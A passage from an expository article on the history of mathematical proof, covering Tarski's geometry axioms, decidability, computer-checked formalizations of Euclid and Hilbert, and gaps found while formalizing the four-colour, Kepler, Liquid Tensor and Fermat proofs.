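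One of the dropped axioms was that if b is between a and c, it is also between c and a. This needs a proof, even though it looks like a convention about notation. Suppose B(abc). Extending bc by zero length gives B(bcc). Axiom 7, with p = b and q = c, then gives a point x with B(bxb) and B(cxa). By axiom 6, x is b, so B(cba).

The same substitution shows that if B(abd) and B(bcd), then B(abc). Axiom 7, Pasch's axiom, implies these facts about the order of points on a line because Tarski allows its triangle to be flat. In *Towards an Independent Version of Tarski's System of Geometry*, Boutry, Kastenbaum and Saintier (2024) restrict Pasch's axiom to triangles that are not flat and restore symmetry as a separate axiom, because they think each axiom should capture one limited property.

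Connectivity was much harder to remove. It is the assumption that if b is between a and c and between a and d, and a and b are different points, then c is between a and d or d is between a and c. This means a segment cannot fork when one extends it. The ancient philosopher Zeno of Sidon had objected that Euclid's I.1 is inconclusive unless one assumes that two straight lines cannot share a segment. Gupta proved a closely related form of connectivity, and Beeson describes the proof as having an elaborate diagram of an impossible situation. He adds that Hilbert had in effect assumed this fact by requiring that there be only one way to copy an angle.

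Makarios removed axiom 1 in 2013 by changing the end of axiom 5 from cd ≡ c′d′ to dc ≡ c′d′. If a and b are different points, we can extend ba beyond a by its own length to x. We then apply the new axiom to two identical figures in which x, a and b take the places of a, b and c, and a also takes the place of d. This gives ab ≡ ba, as axiom 1 did. Geometers would read both versions of axiom 5 as the same statement, but only because they already take axiom 1 for granted. A shorter list of axioms therefore does not always assume less, since another axiom may now include what the dropped one stated. Makarios suspects that Tarski had used the same device before 1959, when he reversed three letters in Pasch's axiom and dropped symmetry.

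The usual way to show that an axiom cannot be removed is to find a model in which it alone is false. In a 2012 master's thesis, Makarios used a computer to verify such a proof for the axiom of parallels, Axiom 10. Boutry and colleagues checked it again in Rocq, using a plane consisting only of the points inside a circle of radius 1. Betweenness has its ordinary meaning there, but a different formula for distance makes lengths grow without limit towards the edge, so one can still extend any segment by any length. For a = (0, 0), b = (0, 1/2), c = (1/2, 0) and t = (1/2, 1/2), the axiom requires points x = (0, s) and y = (r, 0) with t between them, so 1/r + 1/s must equal 2. But r and s are both less than 1 inside the circle, so 1/r + 1/s is greater than 2 and no such points exist.

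Boutry and colleagues have checked such models for ten of the thirteen axioms in their variant of Gupta's list. When they wrote in 2024, it was still not known whether the standard eleven axioms are all independent. They also found a misprint in one of Gupta's models and a false axiom in an article by Tarski and Givant (1999). The axiom was meant to limit space to n dimensions by requiring all points equally far from n given points to lie on one line. It fails in four dimensions, where the points equally far from the four corners of a square fill a plane. Makarios found that one of Gupta's axioms, as printed, lacks a condition and is false in the ordinary plane. All these errors are in work by specialists in exact axioms, and others found them when they had to use the statements literally.

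### Why every sentence has an answer

Tarski proved that the models of his axioms are exactly the coordinate planes over real closed fields. A real closed field is an ordered number system in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The real numbers are one example. Another is the smaller system of real roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, which lacks π. Tarski had already shown that any sentence about numbers written using only addition, multiplication, order and logical signs is either true in all real closed fields or false in all of them.

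Tarski's theory is therefore complete, meaning that its eleven axioms prove or refute every sentence about points in its language. If a proof of such a sentence has a gap but the sentence is true in the ordinary plane, it can be proved from the axioms without any further assumption. Euclid's five postulates don't guarantee this for Proposition I.1.

The theory is also decidable, meaning a mechanical procedure can determine whether any sentence follows from the axioms. The procedure first replaces each point with two coordinates. Equal distance becomes an equation between sums of squares, and betweenness becomes an equation and two inequalities. The procedure then eliminates the quantifiers ("there is a number" and "for all numbers") one at a time. It replaces each quantifier and the conditions it governs with polynomial conditions on the remaining variables, until only a statement about particular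 numbers is left.

A small example is the question of whether some point (x, y) is at distance r from both ends of the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Such a point must satisfy x² + y² = r² and (x − 1)² + y² = r². Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 1/2, which eliminates x and leaves the question of whether some y satisfies y² = r² − 1/4. Such a real number y exists exactly when r² ≥ 1/4, a condition that no longer contains y. The condition holds for r = 1, which is the case in Euclid's I.1. It fails for r = 1/4, so the claim that such a point exists for every positive r is false.

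Eliminating y uses the fact that every nonnegative number has a square root. This fails in the rational plane, because 3/4 has no rational square root. The calculation therefore assumes that a square root exists at the same point where Euclid's proof assumes that the circles meet.

The procedure is often too slow to use. Makowsky (2017), in *Can one design a geometry engine?*, reports that the best general methods take doubly exponential time, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a sentence of length n. No method can do much better on sentences that alternate freely between "for all" and "there is", because the proved lower bound for these is also doubly exponential.

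### Where decidability ends

Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a result for the arithmetic of whole numbers. In the version given in *Foundations* (2020), a consistent theory is incomplete if it contains a small amount of arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. The theorem does not apply to Tarski's geometry because the language of that geometry cannot define the whole numbers. Once quantifiers are eliminated, any formula about one number x is a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in x. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots and keeps its sign between them, so the formula can pick out only finitely many single points and intervals, and not the whole numbers, which are infinitely many separate points.

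Julia Robinson proved in 1949 that a formula can pick out the whole numbers among the rational numbers, and *The model theory of perfectoid fields* (2026) notes that the theory of the rationals is therefore undecidable. Adding the irrational numbers makes the theory simpler, because the theory of the real numbers is decidable.

Tarski also considered a modest extension of his language that adds variables for finite sets of points. It can express theorems about polygons with any number of sides and about the area of a circle, and it can define the whole numbers. A number n is a whole number from 0 up if some finite set contains n and also contains m − 1 whenever it contains a number m other than 0. Because the set is finite, counting down from n must end at 0. This version interprets arithmetic, so it is undecidable. Whether Euclidean geometry is decidable therefore depends on the system,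 as *First-Order Axiom Systems E_d and E_da Extending Tarski's E_2* (2025) warns.

Weakening the axioms can destroy decidability too. Replacing the schema with the single axiom that a segment from inside a circle to outside it meets the circle gives the geometry of ruler and compass. This geometry is incomplete because it cannot prove that every angle can be divided into three equal parts. Tarski conjectured that no finite part of his full theory is decidable, and Martin Ziegler proved this in 1982. According to *Finite Undecidability in Fields I* (2022), Ziegler's construction gives, for any finite list of axioms true of the real numbers, a number system that satisfies the list and has an undecidable theory, and every weaker theory in the same language is also undecidable. Makowsky shows how the result carries over to ruler-and-compass geometry and to Hilbert's plane axioms without continuity.

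The proofs of these results also had gaps. A proof of Tarski's conjecture announced in 1974 contained a mistake that nobody could repair. A proof that transfers undecidability from number systems to planes must also show that every number system of the right kind comes from some plane. Makowsky found published proofs that omitted this step. He wonders whether a proof checker would have exposed the omission.

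Tarski proved that a sentence about all points follows from axioms 1–10 alone if it is true in the ordinary plane and does not assert that some further point exists. Any counterexample in a smaller plane would still be a counterexample after the missing points were added. Many school theorems have this form, such as the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet. Even if the usual proof of such a theorem assumes that certain circles cross, another proof doesn't need that assumption.

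### Checking a proof and finding one

Undecidability limits the search for proofs, but a program can still check any formal proof it is given. The proof has finitely many lines, and the program can check each one against the axioms and the rules of logic. For an axiom schema, it only has to recognize whether a line fits the template. The check therefore always ends, in ruler-and-compass geometry and arithmetic as well as in Tarski's full system.

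A program can also look for a proof by generating every possible text in order of length and checking each one. It eventually finds a proof if the sentence is a theorem, but otherwise it may run forever, and a person watching it cannot tell whether a proof is still to come. In a complete theory, either the sentence or its negation has a proof, so a program that searches for both at once always finishes. This is why Tarski could infer decidability from completeness.

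In an undecidable theory, no computable formula can bound the length of a theorem's shortest proof in terms of the theorem's length. With such a bound, a program could decide whether any statement is a theorem by checking every text up to that length for a proof. Ruler-and-compass geometry is undecidable, so some of its short theorems must have enormously long proofs, though a program could check any of those proofs line by line.

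## Computer re-checking of Euclid and Hilbert

A program can check any formal proof line by line, but someone has to write the proof first, and until 2017 nobody had tried to write formal versions of Euclid's own arguments. Hilbert and Tarski had reached his theorems by defining addition and multiplication of segments geometrically and using these to introduce coordinates. That supports the theorems but doesn't check Euclid's proofs. Beeson and colleagues set out to check the proofs of all 48 propositions in Book I, following Euclid's axioms and arguments as closely as they could. Other researchers have done similar work on Hilbert's book.

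### Choosing axioms close to Euclid's

Beeson and colleagues used a language like Tarski's, with points, betweenness and equal distance, and added circles because Euclid's constructions need them. They kept Euclid's parallel postulate in a form that mentions only points. They added axioms about betweenness, two versions of Pasch's axiom, Tarski's five-segment axiom in place of Euclid's Proposition I.4, and axioms about when circles meet lines and other circles. They dropped the postulate that all right angles are equal because they could prove it. Tarski had merged several facts into one axiom by allowing flat triangles, but they preferred a separate axiom for each picture a reader would have to draw, even if that made the list longer.

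The choice of axioms can determine whether one of Euclid's propositions is needed. In I.2, Euclid copies a given length to a given point, using a compass that closes when lifted from the page. Hilbert and Tarski assume that one can extend a line by any given length, which makes I.2 unnecessary. Beeson and colleagues assume only that one can extend a line by some amount, and that a line through a point inside a circle meets the circle on both sides of that point. To extend AB beyond B by the length BC, one draws the circle around B through C and extends AB until it meets the circle. This is enough for Euclid's proof of I.2, and from I.2 they derive extension by any length.

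The wording of the circle axiom also matters. A weaker version says that a segment from a point inside a circle to a point outside it meets the circle. To drop a perpendicular to a line in I.12, Euclid draws a circle that cuts the line twice. With the weaker axiom, one must first show that the line has points outside the circle, which takes the triangle inequality, I.20. But I.20 depends on I.19, I.19 depends on I.7, and the team could repair I.7 only by using dropped perpendiculars. They avoided this circularity by choosing the stronger axiom, which requires only that the line have a point inside the circle. Perpendiculars can also be constructed without the stronger axiom, as Gupta had done in 1965 without using any circles.

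Euclid's last books are about solids, so the team added no axiom confining all points to one plane, and a "circle" may therefore be a sphere. They also needed axioms for what Euclid calls equal figures, meaning figures of equal area. From Proposition I.35 onwards, Euclid adds equal triangles to equal figures or cuts them off, citing only the common notions about adding and subtracting equals.

### From 48 propositions to 235 theorems

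The team wrote their proofs in a small language in which every formula is a string of letters. For example, BEABC means that B is between A and C, and EEABCD means that AB equals CD. Each line of a proof contains a formula and, where needed, the name of the axiom, definition or earlier theorem that justifies it. All the theorems are on a master list, and the proof of each theorem may cite only those listed before it, which prevents circular arguments. The team checked the proofs with their own program while writing them. They then used short scripts to translate the proofs for HOL Light and Rocq, and checked them again in both systems. The HOL Light translation has almost twenty thousand lines.

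Their 2018 paper counts 235 theorems. About seventy belong to what the authors call "Book Zero", the elementary facts about order and equal lengths that Euclid uses without mention. About a hundred others are either variants of his propositions or lemmas that his proofs require. One example is that the perpendicular from the right angle of a triangle meets the longest side between its ends. Beeson gives the total as 245 in his 2021 article without explaining the difference. He also mentions a proof there that an angle has only one bisector, which Book I doesn't need, so the collection may have grown.

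More than half of the inferences show only that points do or do not lie on one line. The formal proof of I.16 has about 120 inferences, but only 15 remain when Beeson hides the routine ones. One of the 15 applies Pasch's axiom, a step missing from Euclid's proof. The number of added steps is therefore a poor measure of how much was wrong with a proof.

### Incomplete proofs and wrong ones

Most of Euclid's arguments survive once someone adds the missing axiom, definition or step. The table shows some of the corrections that Beeson lists.

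| Proposition | What is missing | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| I.12, dropping a perpendicular | A reason why the circle cuts the line | The axiom on lines and circles |
| I.22, a triangle with three given sides | A reason why the two circles meet | The axiom on two circles |
| I.33, joining the ends of equal parallel segments | A meaning for "in the same direction" | A condition that the diagonals meet |
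| I.39, equal triangles on one base | A meaning for "same side", and any use of it | Tarski's definition |
| I.46, constructing a square | A definition of "square" that fits its use | A definition with four right angles |

In 2018 the team judged two of Euclid's proofs, those of I.7 and I.9, to be wrong rather than incomplete. I.7 says that if triangles ABC and ABD have AC = AD and BC = BD, with C and D on the same side of AB, then C and D are the same point. To prove this, Euclid supposes that C and D differ and joins them.

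1. Since AC = AD, angles ACD and ADC are equal, by I.5.
2. Angle DCB is part of angle ACD, so it is smaller than ACD and therefore smaller than ADC.
3. Angle ADC is part of angle CDB, so DCB is smaller than CDB.
4. But BC = BD, so DCB and CDB are equal, again by I.5. This is a contradiction.

Euclid takes step 2 from his drawing, in which AD and BC cross. In three dimensions, they need not cross. Let A be (−1, 0, 0), B be (1, 0, 0), C be (0, 1, 0) and D be (0, 0, 1). Then AC = AD and BC = BD, as the proposition requires. Triangles ACD and BCD are equilateral, so angles DCB and ACD are both 60 degrees and step 2 is false. Euclid never uses the condition that C and D lie on the same side of AB, which would exclude this example. Even in a plane, he would have to rule out a point D inside triangle ABC, where AD and BC would not cross.

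Step 4 is also faulty because Euclid assumes that one angle cannot be both equal to and smaller than another. This is a difficult theorem if angles are defined through points, as the team defined them, and they regard it as the real content of I.7. Since their proof of I.7 uses perpendiculars, they had to prove the early propositions in the order 1, 3, 15, 5, 4, 10, 12, 7, 6, 8, 9, 11. Hilbert avoids the difficulty with his axiom on copying angles.

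I.9, on bisecting an angle, is easier to repair than the team first thought. The point Euclid constructs can coincide with the corner of the angle, and he never shows that his bisector runs inside the angle. In 2018 the team called the proof "fatally flawed" and replaced it with a complicated one based on Gupta's work. Beeson later adopted a proof by Proclus, which he says he had not studied enough at the time. Let C be the corner, with equal lengths CA and CB marked off on the arms. Choose E on CA and D on CB so that AE = BD. By Pasch's axiom, AD and BE cross at a point F. The angles at A and B in triangle ABC are equal, so triangles ABE and BAD are congruent by I.4. Angles FAB and FBA are therefore equal, and AF = BF by I.6. The sides of triangle ACF then equal those of triangle BCF, so CF bisects the angle. F also lies inside the angle by Pasch's axiom. With this proof, I.9 can again come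 before I.10.

The team also considered strengthening the two-circle axiom to give a meeting point on a chosen side of the line through the centres. They accept that this would have let them fix Euclid's own proof of I.9, but they sensibly rejected it because it would amount to assuming that midpoints and perpendiculars exist, which Euclid proves. So the same page of Euclid contains either an error or an omission, depending on which axiom one thinks he had in mind. The computer could not settle that question; it could only confirm that each repaired proof works from the axioms the team gave it.

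Beeson and colleagues found that Euclid lacked axioms about circles and order, left many gaps that they could fill, assumed some things he could have proved, and treated some difficult theorems as common notions. They also found what they call "out and out errors" in Propositions I.7 and I.9. But every proposition in Book I is true, and the postulates and definitions needed little change. In 2021 Beeson described the checked proofs as achieving what Gerolamo Saccheri had promised in the title of a 1733 book, *Euclid Vindicated from Every Blemish*. He adds that some of the faults had gone unnoticed through two thousand years of commentary.

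### A contradiction in the checkers' own axioms

A proof assistant will accept proofs from axioms that contradict one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. The team therefore also proved, in Rocq and HOL Light, that their axioms are true in the ordinary coordinate plane. While doing this, they found that their original axioms about equal figures were inconsistent.

One of these axioms covered two triangles that share a side and lie on opposite sides of it. Together they form a quadrilateral, and replacing them with equal triangles was supposed to give an equal quadrilateral. Another was that cutting equal triangles off equal quadrilaterals leaves equal quadrilaterals.

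A rectangle with sides 1 and 2 consists of two triangles of area 1, and so does the quadrilateral with corners A = (0, 0), B = (2, 2), D = (1, 0) and E = (2, −2), whose two triangles share the side AD. The first axiom therefore makes the quadrilateral and the rectangle equal. But the quadrilateral has a dent at D. Let C be the point a quarter of the way from D to B. Triangle CDE has area 1/2, but it lies in the dent, outside the figure, so "cutting it off" to leave ABCE increases the area from 2 to 2½. Cutting a triangle of area 1/2 off a corner of the rectangle leaves 1½. The second axiom would make these two results equal.

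The team repaired the first axiom by requiring the diagonals to meet, which excludes figures with dents. They could have changed the other axiom instead, but then Euclid's proof of I.43 would have needed extra steps. Proving that all the equal-figure axioms hold in the plane took about six thousand lines of HOL Light. The axiom that congruent triangles are equal took nearly two thousand of those lines, though it looks obvious.

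The team also had to check that their formal statements matched Euclid's. Others had independently formalized many of these propositions, and a comparison of the two versions showed only minor differences.

### Steps that Hilbert left out

Meikle and Fleuriot (2003), in *Formalizing Hilbert's Grundlagen in Isabelle/Isar*, formalized part of Hilbert's book in the proof assistant Isabelle and compared the result with his prose. According to Scott (2015), in *Ordered Geometry in Hilbert's Grundlagen der Geometrie*, they suggested that some of Hilbert's proofs have logical gaps and unstated assumptions. Scott formalized the first two groups of axioms again, in HOL Light. Hilbert often omits steps in this part of the book, but Scott found his deductions valid.

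A short example is the theorem that between any two points A and C there is a third. Hilbert took this as an axiom in the first edition but proves it in the tenth. He chooses a point E off the line AC, extends AE beyond E to F, and extends FC beyond C to G. The line EG crosses side AF of triangle ACF at E, so by Pasch's axiom it also crosses AC or FC. It meets the line FC only at G, which is outside the segment FC, so it must cross AC at a point between A and C.

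Pasch's axiom applies only if A, C and F are not on one line and EG passes through none of them. Hilbert doesn't verify this. If EG passed through A, for instance, it would be the line AE, which contains F. Since it would contain both F and G, it would also contain C, and E would be on the line AC after all. Scott's first formal proof of the theorem, written by hand, had 22 steps, mostly because of conditions like these. With a program to find such routine steps, the proof needed only five, which follow Hilbert's text closely.

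Hermann Weyl claimed that Hilbert's deductions contain no gaps. Scott concedes that if we take Weyl literally, Meikle and Fleuriot are right that Hilbert's book is full of missing assumptions and lemmas. But Scott doesn't think Hilbert was trying to state every assumption and lemma, and asks only that each conclusion follow and that the proofs spell out the difficult parts.

Some omissions are larger. In the first edition Hilbert assumed that every plane contains three points not on one line. He later assumed only that every plane contains a point, and did not print a proof of the stronger statement. Scott supplies one. Let A be a point on the plane α and B a point off it, and choose C off the line AB. The plane β through A, B and C shares A with α, so by one of Hilbert's axioms it shares a second point D. Now choose E off β. The plane through A, B and E also shares a second point F with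 α. That plane meets β only in the line AB, which meets α only at A, so F cannot be on the line AD, and A, D and F are the three points required.

Hilbert also states without proof that every polygon divides the plane into two regions. In *Compass-free Navigation of Mazes*, Scott and Fleuriot (2016) compare proving this to navigating a maze without being able to judge distances or tell left from right, because Hilbert's first two groups of axioms don't involve lengths or angles. In a thesis, Scott gives a computer-checked proof and argues that the first published proof, by Oswald Veblen, is almost certainly invalid.

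Formalizing Hilbert also required deciding what he meant. His axiom that "there exist at least two points on a line" could apply to every line or only to some line. Under the second reading, there could be a line with no points on it. Scott assumed Hilbert didn't intend to allow this, and so applied the axiom to every line.

### Where Hilbert's whole numbers come from

Hilbert's axiom of Archimedes refers to a whole number of copies of a segment, but Scott and Fleuriot (2019) point out in *Where are the Natural Numbers in Hilbert's Foundations of Geometry?* that he has not yet defined whole numbers. Hilbert wanted a purely geometric theory and later defines arithmetic using segments, so they ask whether whole numbers can be defined geometrically too.

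Hilbert's first group of axioms does not guarantee infinitely many points, because the four corners, six edges and four faces of a tetrahedron satisfy all of it. The axioms of order rule out such finite models, since they require another point between any two. But this alone does not single out a definite sequence of points that could serve as the numbers.

Scott and Fleuriot construct such a sequence inside a triangle ACD. Let B be a point between A and C, and O a point between C and D. The sequence begins at O and moves along the segment OA towards A. For each point N in the sequence, the line CN meets AD at a point D′, and the next point is where BD′ crosses AO. For example, let A be (0, 0), B be (1, 0), C be (2, 0), D be (0, 2) and O be (1, 1). The line CO meets AD at D, and BD crosses AO at (2/3, 2/3). The next points are (1/2, 1/2) and (2/5, 2/5), and after n steps both coordinates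 are 2/(n + 2). In general, Pasch's axiom ensures that each new point is strictly between A and the previous one, so the sequence never returns to O.

Starting the same construction elsewhere on the segment would give other sequences. Scott and Fleuriot therefore take the smallest set that contains the starting diagram and, for each diagram in it, the next one. They checked in HOL Light that this set has the properties of the whole numbers. The definition refers to all sets of diagrams, which can't be done in Tarski's language. Hilbert's first two groups of axioms can therefore fill the gap only in a logic that allows statements about sets. A reader who takes whole numbers to be part of logic would see no gap here.

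### When versions of the parallel postulate are equivalent

Like Proclus, later geometers tried to prove the parallel postulate and failed. Beeson notes that Adrien-Marie Legendre published three different mistaken proofs. Geometers have since collected many statements that they call equivalent to the postulate. In *Parallel postulates and continuity axioms*, Boutry, Gries, Narboux and Schreck (2019) used Rocq to compare 34 of them, starting from Tarski's axioms for the plane but leaving out those about parallels and continuity. They sorted the versions into four groups, within which each version implies the others without any extra assumption. Proving a version in one group from a version in another can require an extra assumption, but all 34 are equivalent if the axiom of Archimedes is assumed. They also restricted proof by contradiction, which separates some versions that ordinary logic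 would treat as equivalent.

Two of the best-known versions of the parallel postulate are that a line has only one parallel through a given point, and that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles. The usual school proof derives the second from the first by drawing a parallel to one side of the triangle through the opposite corner.

To prove the converse, let P be a point off a line l, and let Q be the foot of the perpendicular from P to l. The line m through P at right angles to PQ doesn't meet l. We must show that any other line n through P, at an angle θ to m, does meet l. On the side where n slopes towards l, mark R₁ on l so that QR₁ = PQ. Triangle PQR₁ has a right angle and two equal sides, so its angle at R₁ is 45 degrees. Next mark R₂ on l beyond R₁ so that R₁R₂ = PR₁. Since the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, angle PR₂Q is half of 45 degrees. Repeating this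 halves the angle each time. Once the angle is smaller than θ, n is inside the angle between PQ and the latest line PR, so it meets l.

The last step assumes that repeated halving eventually makes the angle smaller than θ. This follows from the axiom of Archimedes but not from the other axioms. One counterexample uses coordinates from a number system that has square roots of positive numbers but also infinitely large numbers, and keeps only the points whose coordinates are not infinitely large. Every triangle in this plane still has angles adding up to two right angles. But if ε is positive and smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n, the line y = 1 − εx would meet the horizontal axis only at x = 1/ε, which is infinitely large and so outside the plane. That line and y = 1 therefore both pass through (0, 1) and are both parallel to the axis. The computer-checked proof shows that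 the axiom of Archimedes suffices for the equivalence, and a model like this shows that the equivalence can fail without it.

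## Large modern theorems whose proofs were repaired during formalization

Book I of Euclid was small enough for three people to check in full. Modern proofs can run to thousands of pages and may depend on long computer calculations, so few people read one in full. Since about 2000, teams have formalized several of the most famous of these proofs. Some teams wanted to settle a doubt about a proof, and others wanted to test what a proof assistant could handle.

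### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that countries sharing a border have different colours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of this, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Kempe knew that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He supposed that some map needs five colours, took one with as few countries as possible, and picked a country X in it with at most five neighbours. Four colours are enough for the rest of the map, and one of them can be used for X unless its neighbours already use all four.

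Suppose X has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in clockwise order. Consider the chain of all countries that can be reached from the red neighbour by passing only through red and blue countries. If this chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, exchanging red and blue throughout it keeps the colouring valid and leaves red free for X. If it does include the blue neighbour, the chain and X form a ring that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. The green and yellow chain from the green neighbour therefore cannot reach the yellow neighbour, and exchanging colours in that chain leaves green free for X.

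If X has five neighbours, their colours might be blue (B₁), red, blue (B₂), yellow and green in clockwise order. If a single exchange starting at the red neighbour doesn't free a colour for X, a red–yellow ring and a red–green ring must both pass through X. The red–yellow ring cuts B₂ off from the green neighbour, so Kempe exchanged blue and green in the chain from B₂. The red–green ring cuts B₁ off from the yellow neighbour, so he exchanged blue and yellow in the chain from B₁. He concluded that X no longer had a blue neighbour and could be coloured blue.

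Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Either exchange is valid alone, but making one can invalidate the other. Both rings contain red countries, so they can cross, and part of the red–green ring may lie on B₂'s side of the red–yellow ring. Exchanging blue and green on that side can turn some of the red–green ring's green countries blue, which breaks the ring. The blue–yellow chain from B₁ may then reach the yellow neighbour, and exchanging blue and yellow along it would turn that neighbour blue. Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which this happens.

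Heawood's map can itself be coloured with four colours, so he had refuted Kempe's proof but not the theorem. He used the sound part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours always suffice. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken first proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by carrying out Kempe's plan with well over a thousand arrangements of countries, all larger than the single country and its neighbours that Kempe had considered. They needed a computer to check, for each arrangement, that a colouring of the rest of the map could always be adjusted to extend to it.

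Many mathematicians were uneasy about Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem. They could not check the computer's part by hand, and the part written for human readers was so long and intricate that few tried. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up trying to check it and published their own proof in 1997. Theirs used 633 arrangements and still depended on programs. Georges Gonthier finished formalizing this version in 2005, in about 60,000 lines of Rocq (then called Coq). He proved inside the proof assistant that his checking programs were correct and then ran them there, so nobody had to trust separate software.

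All 633 arrangements in the proof of the four-color theorem passed Gonthier's formal check. He mostly had to add topology, because printed proofs take facts about regions and their borders from pictures. He described maps by finite tables that record which border comes next around each country and each corner. He then proved a counterpart, for these tables, of the theorem that a closed curve has an inside and an outside. Kempe's argument about rings of countries depends on that fact, much as Euclid's proof of Proposition I.16 depends on a line having two sides.

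### The odd order theorem

Few people doubted the next large theorem Gonthier chose, which Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved in 255 pages in 1963. It says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. A group is a collection of symmetries that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and a solvable group is one that can be built up in stages from the simplest groups, those generated by a single symmetry. Gonthier wanted to know whether a long algebraic proof could be assembled from reusable parts, as large programs are. His team finished in September 2012, after six years, with about 170,000 lines of Coq, including libraries of general algebra.

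The team worked mainly from two later books in which specialists had simplified and rewritten the original argument. The team found small errors and omissions in the books and fixed them along the way. None threatened the theorem, as one would expect after fifty years of study and a complete rewriting. Another formal proof, in Lean, followed on 15 July 2026. According to its project page, *odd-order*, it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the Coq proof was the only earlier formalization.

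### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges, which fill about 74 percent. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of it joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson, that consisted of about 300 pages and a large body of computer calculations. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not certify the calculations. The journal published it anyway. Hales wanted more certainty, and in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formalization took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines.

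The referees had good reason to hesitate. *Gap in the original Hales-Ferguson proof of Kepler* (Paulson, 2015) quotes an exchange in which Timothy Chow remarked that the team had found a nontrivial gap in the original proof about halfway through the project. Hales and five colleagues addressed it in a revision of the proof published in 2010.

Other parts of the proof held up well. Hales had shown that any counterexample would have to correspond to a graph (a diagram of points joined by lines) on a finite list generated by a program. If the program had missed a graph, the proof would have left a case unchecked. Tobias Nipkow and colleagues generated the list again with a program they had proved correct in Isabelle, and found that Hales's list was complete. It was also longer than necessary, and they cut it from 5,128 graphs to 2,771.

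The Flyspeck team finished formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 2014. By then Hales had reorganized much of the argument around a different way of dividing space into cells, which made it easier to formalize. The formal proof therefore settles the conjecture, but it doesn't show that the text the referees read after 1998 was correct.

Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes that formalizing almost any mathematics turns up small gaps. Most are obvious steps left out, and a few are degenerate cases that the author overlooked. His favourite example is Jacques Fleuriot's formalization of proofs from Newton's *Principia*. At one point Newton reasons about infinitely small quantities in a way that the modern theory of them doesn't allow, but Fleuriot reached the same conclusion another way.

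### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a number theorist in Bonn, asked for a formal check of one of his own proofs. He had spent much of 2019 on it and still had small doubts, and he thought nobody else had dared to go through the details. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding parts of analysis, the study of limits and continuous quantities, so that methods from algebra would work there. Their theory of "liquid vector spaces" depended on the theorem he wanted checked, which says that certain Ext groups, which measure algebraic obstructions, are all zero. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the hardest part of the proof in Lean by the end of May 2021 and the full theorem by July 2022.

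Scholze reported in June 2021 that the argument was correct apart from the usual slight imprecisions, but that one of these had worried him. It concerned the size of a class of elements, defined as the infimum of its members' sizes, which is the largest number that none of them falls below. In places the proof relied on some member having exactly that size, but there may be no such member. For example, if the members have sizes 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/3, 1 + 1/4 and so on, the class has size 1, but every member is larger. In such cases one can only choose a member that is slightly too large and carry the excess through all the later inequalities.

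That was dangerous because the proof works only if its constants stay within narrow limits. Scholze said that if a step had needed constants very different from those he had claimed, the argument might have failed. Small changes were enough. The team also corrected a hypothesis in one of the lemmas, and Commelin replaced a complicated algebraic construction with a simpler one. Scholze thought a human referee would probably have missed the problem with the infimum. He had asked for the check because he was worried about such oversights.

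### A lemma behind Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. The AI company Anthropic, announcing its own work on the theorem, writes that a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap two months into the checking. Wiles took about a year to close it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor, and succeeded with an approach he had earlier discarded.

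After that, specialists had no real doubt. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project in 2024 to formalize a modern version of the proof. "Everyone knows the proof is fine", he told an audience in April 2026. His slides, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026), give four reasons for doing it anyway. He wanted to test Lean, to teach it the mathematics involved, and to let readers explore the proof interactively, and part of him wanted to make sure that everything was all right. He asked the audience not to take the last reason too seriously.

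By then his colleagues had found a faulty proof in the foundations. It concerned divided powers, which replace xⁿ/n! in number systems where one cannot divide by n!. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) shows how such denominators arise naturally with the example of integrating a polynomial, which divides each Tⁿ term by n + 1. Alexander Grothendieck suggested avoiding the problem by working in a larger system where all the ratios Tⁿ/n! exist. This led to crystalline cohomology, one of the tools that Wiles and his collaborators used.

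For one variable T and whole-number coefficients, the enlarged system consists of sums of whole-number multiples of 1, T, T²/2!, T³/3! and so on. Products of its elements stay in the system. For example, T times T²/2! is T³/2, which is 3 times T³/3!. The system also contains the divided powers of any element with no constant term. If x = T²/2!, then x²/2! is T⁴/8, which is 3 times T⁴/4!.

In 1965, Norbert Roby set out to prove that this works in general. In place of T, he allowed the elements of any module M over a ring R. A ring is a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, and a module is a collection of things that one can add together and multiply by elements of the ring. There may now be no fractions to calculate with, and one can write the same element in many ways. Roby had to show that an element's divided powers don't depend on how one writes it.

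Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found the mistake while preparing a formalization in Lean. *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (2025) locates it in Roby's 1965 proof of Lemma 8, where he misquotes one of his own theorems. Given a module M over a ring R and a map from R to another ring S, one can build the divided power algebra of M and then allow multiplication by elements of S, or allow that multiplication in M first and then build the algebra. Roby proved in 1963 that both procedures give the same result. When he used the theorem in 1965, he forgot to allow multiplication by S in M before building the algebra in the second procedure.

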